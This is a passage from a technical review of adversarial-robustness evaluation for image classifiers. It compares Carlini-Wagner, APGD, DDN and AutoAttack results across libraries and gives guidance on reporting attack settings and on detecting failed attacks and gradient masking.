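$A_{\text{attack}}$ is the area for the attack under test, $A_{\text{best}}$ the area for the combined best results, and $A_0$ the area for an attack that never succeeds. All three areas stop at the radius where the combined best results leave no image correctly classified.

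Suppose the smallest known distances for four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack finds 1, 2 and 4 but fails on the third image. The areas are 4 for $A_0$, 2.5 for the best results and 2.75 for the attack, which counts the failure as 4. The score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83%. The comparison also includes fixed-radius attacks, which search for the smallest radius at which they succeed, with ten tries sharing the 2,000 queries.

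On CIFAR-10 in L2, the five highest average scores belonged to DDN (92.9), APGD (92.9), targeted APGD (92.2), PDGD, another recent minimum-norm attack (91.7), and FMN (90.8). None of the five versions of the original attack was among them. The table gives each version's score on each network, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 99%. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and TorchAttacks is the adversarial-attacks-pytorch library.

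| | Undefended | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | Certified defence | Masked gradients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 94.4 | 81.3 | 58.2 (88%) | 79.0 (95%) | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 44.0 (76%) | 61.2 (60%) | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 68.8 (61%) | 88.6 | 46.6 (72%) | 58.0 (37%) | 69.4 |
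| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 84.4 (73%) | 44.8 | 60.3 (73%) | 69.3 (51%) | 64.8 |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 92.9 |
| Highest score | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 95.8 | |

The original attack does better on ordinary targets than its averages suggest. The certified defence and the network with masked gradients lower those averages most. On the network with standard adversarial training, three of the five versions scored 94.4 to 95.5, one or two points behind DDN and three or four behind the leader. On adversarially trained networks without a certified defence or masked gradients, the original attack was a little behind the best attacks with the same amount of computation, if the tester chose a good implementation.

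The choice of implementation made more difference than the choice of attack. On the same adversarially trained network, the CleverHans and ART versions differed by nearly 27 points, while the CleverHans version and the best attack overall differed by 3.

A score can be misleading when an implementation often fails. The TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass per image, so it cannot have searched for adversarial examples. By the definition it should score 0, but the appendix gives it 66.2 in L2 on the undefended network and 56.1 on the one with masked gradients. Its success rate on the latter was 34.5%, which is the share of images the network already misclassified. ART's version of the original attack scored 58.0 on the same network with a success rate of 36.9%, so it found adversarial examples for only about 2.4% of the images.

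### Where the queries go

Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the original attack's default search to fit the 2,000-query limit. At two queries per step, the limit allows 1,000 steps, or about 111 for each of nine values of $c$. DDN and FMN use all 1,000 steps in one run. The search over $c$ also hurt EAD, the variant with an added L1 term. EAD came fifth in L1 on CIFAR-10 with a score of 70.0, while the leader scored 93.2.

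Some implementations take fewer steps than others for the same number of queries. ART needs two backward passes per step instead of one because it computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately and then subtracts them. Its L2 version used about 480 forward and 1,520 backward passes, while the CleverHans version used 1,000 of each. TorchAttacks does not search over $c$ and stopped after 163 to 553 forward passes, leaving much of its budget unused.

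Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its size does not set the length of the step, and that none of the first-placed attacks keeps a fixed step size. The original attack instead passes the gradient to Adam with a constant step size.

The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Adam also rescales each pixel's gradient by its recent size. A more specific problem may be the abrupt change in the original attack's gradient at the boundary, where the logit term switches off and leaves only the distance term. Adam's running averages then mix gradients from both sides. Cinà and colleagues compared complete attacks without removing one feature at a time, so their benchmark can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of the computation spent searching over $c$.

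### The L∞ variant

The Carlini-Wagner attack was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10 in L∞. Cinà and colleagues report an average score of 62.5 and a success rate of 86.2% for ART's version, while the best attack, targeted APGD, scored 97.6. AdvLib's version averaged about 63, but for a different reason.

AdvLib's version scored 94.9 on the network with standard adversarial training, compared with 95.9 for AdvLib's own PGD and 99.8 for targeted APGD. AdvLib's version scored 0.6 on the network with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, although it fooled the network on every image, so its perturbations must have been very large. The query limit did not cause the low score, because the attack used only about 610 of its 2,000 queries. Without that network, its average rises to 78.6, still well below those of the best attacks.

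ART's version scored 81.1 on the network with standard adversarial training and failed on about a tenth of the images. It took 2,314 seconds, compared with 265 for AdvLib's version. AdvLib's score of 94.9, like the good L2 scores, shows that the attack can work on an adversarially trained network. But plain PGD with a search over the radius did slightly better, so AdvLib's result is no reason to prefer the attack there.

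### Restarts under a limit

Restarts can make a strong attack look weak when the number of queries is fixed. In L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 with its designers' code and 25.6 with ART's. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which is one in the original code and five in ART. ART therefore used more queries on each radius, and its search ended before it reached the small ones. If every run used its full share of steps, five starts would exhaust the budget after two of the ten radii. In L∞, the original code scored 97.5 and ART's 77.5.

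Versions of APGD differ in their loss as well as their number of starts. On ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2 in L2 and AdvLib's version scored 95.9, and the gap in L∞ was almost as large. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code ran with cross-entropy and AdvLib's with the DLR loss. A gap of nearly 60 points is hard to explain by the loss alone, since the two losses gave similar results on other robust ImageNet networks.

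### Choosing a mixture of attacks

The benchmark ranks attacks individually, but a tester can combine them. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, split a fixed number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average score most per added query. They chose the mixtures on 17 robust networks, tested them on 13 others, and compared them with AutoAttack.

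The pool contained seven attacks, including DDN, FMN and APGD adapted to search for the smallest perturbation. All seven could also target chosen classes, and five could restart from random points. The Carlini-Wagner attack was not in the pool, so the procedure could not select it. The procedure did not select DDN, although DDN had the highest L2 score in the earlier benchmark. An attack adds little to a mixture if the others already break the same images.

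The L2 mixtures give their first large share of queries to ALMA, which adjusts the weight on misclassification during a single run instead of using a new run for each value. In the earlier benchmark, ALMA's average L2 score on CIFAR-10 works out at 76.0, compared with 81.8 for AdvLib's version of the original attack. ALMA did better on the undefended network and the one with standard adversarial training, where it scored 98.9 and 98.4. A low average in that benchmark therefore does not rule an attack out of the pool. But the original attack did not come first on any of the five networks, so the case for including it is weak.

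The table gives the results on the 13 test networks for mixtures of 12,000 queries. The mixture is the stronger attack where its robust accuracy is lower than AutoAttack's. Each comparison uses AutoAttack's usual radius for the norm.

| Norm | Networks where the mixture matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean gain over AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
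| L∞ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

In L2 the mixtures also used fewer queries than AutoAttack on the more robust networks. On seven CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ perturbations, AutoAttack used between 5,872 and 7,006 queries per image. A mixture with 4,000 queries lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.1 to 0.8 points. On the ImageNet networks AutoAttack used fewer than 4,000 queries per image, because it stops attacking an image as soon as it finds an error.

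Under the L∞ norm, which most adversarial training uses, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger even though the mixture used nearly twice as many queries as AutoAttack did in any run. This fits the attacks' different goals, since AutoAttack needs only one error inside the radius, while Scionis and colleagues chose their mixtures to do well over the whole range of radii.

Restarts used 8,700 of the L∞ mixture's 12,000 queries. The base runs were short, at 350 to 500 steps, and after them new starts gained more than longer runs. ART's five starts hurt the attack because they came before the search had reached a small radius. In the mixtures, a restart receives queries only after the base run has received some, and only if it finds smaller perturbations than using those queries elsewhere would.

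All seven attacks in the pool rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their mixtures therefore cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

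## Choosing and reporting settings when testing a defence

Recent defence papers often report a Carlini-Wagner result alongside one from AutoAttack. How much the Carlini-Wagner result adds depends on what AutoAttack already covers and on the settings the tester chose for the Carlini-Wagner run.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* from four attacks with fixed settings.

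| Part | What it does | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | raises cross-entropy inside the radius | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | aims at the nine leading wrong classes, one at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of the same nine classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | searches at random, using the network's scores but no gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

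In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. For an image that survives to the end, the two APGD parts and Square Attack together use 7,000 queries, and FAB's queries are additional.

AutoAttack combines four different attacks because any one of them can fail badly. FAB failed on every image that the k-Winners-Take-All network, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer, had classified correctly, while Square Attack alone lowered that network's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Attacks of similar strength can also succeed on different images. On one network from Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training, the four attacks run separately left robust accuracy at 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, and together they left 29.35%.

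Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported on 48 of them, and the drop exceeded 10 points on 13. On the remaining network, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than a PGD run that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

AutoAttack's developers call it "the minimal test for any new defense" because it needs no tuning and takes about as much computation as the tests in the original papers. It is only a minimum because its settings do not adapt to the defence. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2020 re-evaluation of thirteen defences, researchers read each defence's paper and code for possible weaknesses, then built an attack to exploit them. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), the original tests of all thirteen overestimated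 robustness.

### What a margin-loss run adds

AutoAttack does not include the plain margin loss, but its targeted DLR loss has the same numerator. On strong adversarially trained networks, the margin loss finds few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes 11 CIFAR-10 networks whose designers ran both AutoAttack and the margin-based MultiTargeted attack. Adding MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or 1 to 13 of the 10,000 test images.

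The margin loss is also redundant on Atzmon and colleagues' network, where the 40.22% robust accuracy under AutoAttack almost exactly matches the result of the best PGD run with the margin loss. That run needed much less computation, at 500 gradients per image, so it makes a good quick check while a defence is in development. But it cannot replace AutoAttack, because it overstated the robustness of another of Wang and Zhang's networks by about 30 points.

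The DLR loss can work poorly when its denominator becomes tiny, a problem the plain margin loss avoids. This happened when Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that adds a rejection class for suspicious inputs, because the defence's scores become almost equal far from the training data. On 100 images, APGD left robust accuracy at 20% with the DLR loss and 2% with cross-entropy.

Even so, AutoAttack as a whole would have caught the problem through its cross-entropy attack. Cross-entropy loses its gradient when the top logit is far ahead of the others, while the DLR denominator shrinks when the top logits are close together, so the two problems cannot occur on the same image at the same point in a search.

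The margin loss is more useful as the basis of an attack designed for one defence. For example, the tester can exclude a rejection class from the wrong classes so that the search does not end there. Pintor and colleagues made a similar change, ran the attack for longer, and lowered the same defence's robust accuracy from the original 75% to 3%.

### A procedure

The attack should use the norm and radius of the defence's claimed robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest starting with PGD for L∞, the original Carlini-Wagner attack for L2 and EAD for L1. If a network is claimed to be robust only under L∞, an L2 attack can be informative but does not refute the claim.

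Evaluations should list all the attack settings instead of just the label "CW". The table shows what a complete description could look like for CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Original attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and radius | L2, no limit | L∞, 8/255 |
| κ | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty constant $c$ | 9 values, starting from 0.001 | none |
| Steps | 10,000 for each value | 100 |
| Step size | 0.01, with Adam | 2/255 |
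| Starting points | 1, the original image | 10, random |
| Targets | each of the nine wrong classes | any wrong class |
| Image kept | the closest one that fools the network | any one that fools the network |
| Most queries per image | 1,620,000 | 2,000 |
| Result | mean and median distance | robust accuracy on all 10,000 images |

The description should also give the library and its version, because implementations of the same attack differ a lot. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) makes the more general point that a flawed attack tool can invalidate any robustness claim based on it.

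Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks returned the last image of a run even if only an earlier one had fooled the network. In the original test of a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, this mistake hid successful attacks on 33% of the images. A short wrapper that checks every step and keeps the best image fixes it.

The tester then keeps doubling the number of steps, with everything else fixed, until robust accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks at 8/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one pixel level, though attacking one defence took a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Stopping early can invalidate a result. One ensemble defence had 48% robust accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 0% under 100.

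The number of random starts needs its own doubling test, since a run that has entered a loop gains nothing from more steps. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 starts have worked well in the past. Later runs can skip images that an earlier run has broken, so even a tenfold increase in starts at the end takes a manageable amount of compute. The acceptable change from doubling depends on the gain the defence claims. If the claimed gain is half a percentage point on 10,000 images, which is 50 images, the settings are not good enough if doubling them breaks another 40.

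### Counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it

Let $r_a(x)$ be 1 if the network still classifies input $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand side of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a r_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x r_a(x)$$

The left-hand side takes the worst attack for each input, and the right-hand side takes the single attack with the lowest average. The two sides are equal only if one attack breaks every input that the others break. In this invented example, the network misclassifies input 1 even without an attack.

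| Input | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Square Attack | Survives all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 8 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 9 | right | right | right | yes |
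| 10 | right | right | right | yes |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 40% | 70% | 20% |

The combined figure is half the lowest single figure. Square Attack breaks input 8, which both gradient attacks miss, even though it looks useless on its own. The average of the three attacks, 53%, doesn't correspond to anything an attacker would face. From the three separate figures, a reader can tell only that the combined figure is between 0% and 40%, so the paper has to calculate it. On real networks, the attacks overlap much more and the drop is usually a few points or less.

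### Signs that an attack has failed

Some results are impossible if the attack works. With no limit on the perturbation, robust accuracy must be zero. With an L∞ radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues point out that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a median distance above 9 from a minimum-norm attack means that it has missed closer examples.

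Other signs come from comparing runs. A larger radius should never lower the success rate, and many steps should beat one. Attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't, image by image as well as on average. Cases like input 8 in the table above deserve a closer look. One such image may be chance, but many suggest gradient masking.

Pintor and colleagues turned signs like these into six automatic checks.

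| Sign | What the check looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero or its calculation fails | attack the logits, or approximate the layer that blocks the gradient |
| Unstable loss | the loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | average over random perturbations |
| Silent success | an earlier image fooled the network but the last one did not | keep the best image |
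| Unfinished search | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | use more steps or a different step size |
| Failed transfer | the image fools a stand-in network but not the defended one | attack the complete defence |
| Failure without a limit | the attack fails even when the perturbation can be any size | change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to defences whose published tests were known to be wrong. Following the remedies lowered robust accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation and from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All. None of the checks indicated a problem for an ordinary adversarially trained network, which had 48% robust accuracy under PGD.

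Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD, with no limit on the perturbation, on ten images from each of six newer robust networks. It failed on all ten images for one network and on two to five for each of the others, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for at least Carmon and colleagues' network. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 59.53%, and RobustBench still listed no lower figure in April 2026. A search through all possible images may get stuck in places that a search within 8/255 never reaches, so such failures are a reason to try other attacks but don't prove the published figure wrong.

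*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) contains a result that calls for these checks. It reports that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46.08% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD at an L2 radius of 7.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius is 14 times the usual limit of 0.5, at which Rony's attack reduced an ordinary network to 0.1% accuracy. The paper attributes the result to the smoothness of deep residual networks, but a failed attack is a likelier explanation unless the radius is on a much larger pixel scale. A gradient-free attack or an unlimited radius would help settle the question.

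### What "CW" results in recent papers tell the reader

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* specifies the L2 norm for its Carlini-Wagner attack, but for the other settings it gives only a link to a code repository. Its PGD and AutoAttack runs use L∞. The paper reports that deeper networks need larger perturbations before the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds on every image. Without the number of steps or the range of $c$, a reader cannot tell whether the deeper networks are harder to fool or need a longer search.

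Zhao and colleagues give step counts for three versions of PGD but none for "C&W". A "C&W" column without step counts can still be informative if it follows AutoAttack closely. For six adversarially trained networks in *Robust Alignment*, robust accuracy was 1.5 to 2.1 points higher under "C&W" than under AutoAttack, and 3.6 to 4.5 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. A reader could estimate the "C&W" column from the AutoAttack column, or the reverse, fairly well.

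Gonçalves and colleagues show why that estimate is not safe to rely on for a new defence. They tested two earlier add-on modules, CAS and CIFS, which suppress some of a network's internal channels.

| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, "C&W" | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, "C&W" | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.19% | 44.28% | 24.28% | 21.26% |
| With CAS | 50.20% | 43.40% | 24.82% | 20.12% |
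| With CIFS | 49.06% | 43.65% | 24.35% | 20.41% |

Both modules appear to improve robustness on both datasets under "C&W", but both reduce it under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the two attacks differs by 3.9 points for the plain network and 6.8 points with CAS. A "C&W" column can therefore be misleading even about whether a change helps or hurts. Combining "C&W" with the paper's single-step and PGD attacks, image by image, did not fix this, as CAS still scored 0.9 points higher than the plain network.

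Reports of AutoAttack results should also state which attacks and test images were used, so that readers can judge how these choices affect the figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports leaving out FAB and using a fixed quarter of the test images. Leaving out an attack can only raise robust accuracy, and with 2,500 images a figure near 70% has a margin of error of about ±1.8 points. Comparisons between networks in the paper are more reliable because all are tested on the same images, but its figures should not be compared with leaderboard figures to the nearest tenth of a point.

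### How RobustBench marks doubtful results

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to test networks in a standard way using AutoAttack. They exclude networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached, and lists this next to the AutoAttack figure.

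In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L∞ perturbations of 8/255 had 99 entries. The leading network, a very large one trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had 73.71% robust accuracy and classified 93.68% of unperturbed images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' network was 79th, with 44.04% robust accuracy. For 83 of the 99 entries, AutoAttack gave the lowest recorded robust accuracy, although for many of them this may only mean that nobody had submitted another attack.

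A separate column flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. AutoAttack raises the warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, since a gradient-free attack should find almost no new adversarial examples at that stage. Croce and colleagues added the rule after testing the k-Winners-Take-All network, on which Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks. Increasing Square Attack from one restart to 30 then lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

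Only two entries carry the warning: the k-Winners-Take-All network and one with a differential-equation layer. AutoAttack gave the second a robust accuracy of 71.28%, but adversarial examples transferred from the network it was built on lowered this to 64.20%. Another 32 entries, including Mądry and colleagues' network, are marked "Unknown".

The rule misses some overestimates. MeanSparse, an add-on that sparsifies the internal features of a trained network, has two leaderboard entries, and neither carries the warning. Their robust accuracy was 75.28% and 72.08% under AutoAttack, but fell to 73.10% and 68.94% under APGD with an approximate gradient for the added operation. The first entry has the highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard, but the lower figure puts it in second place.
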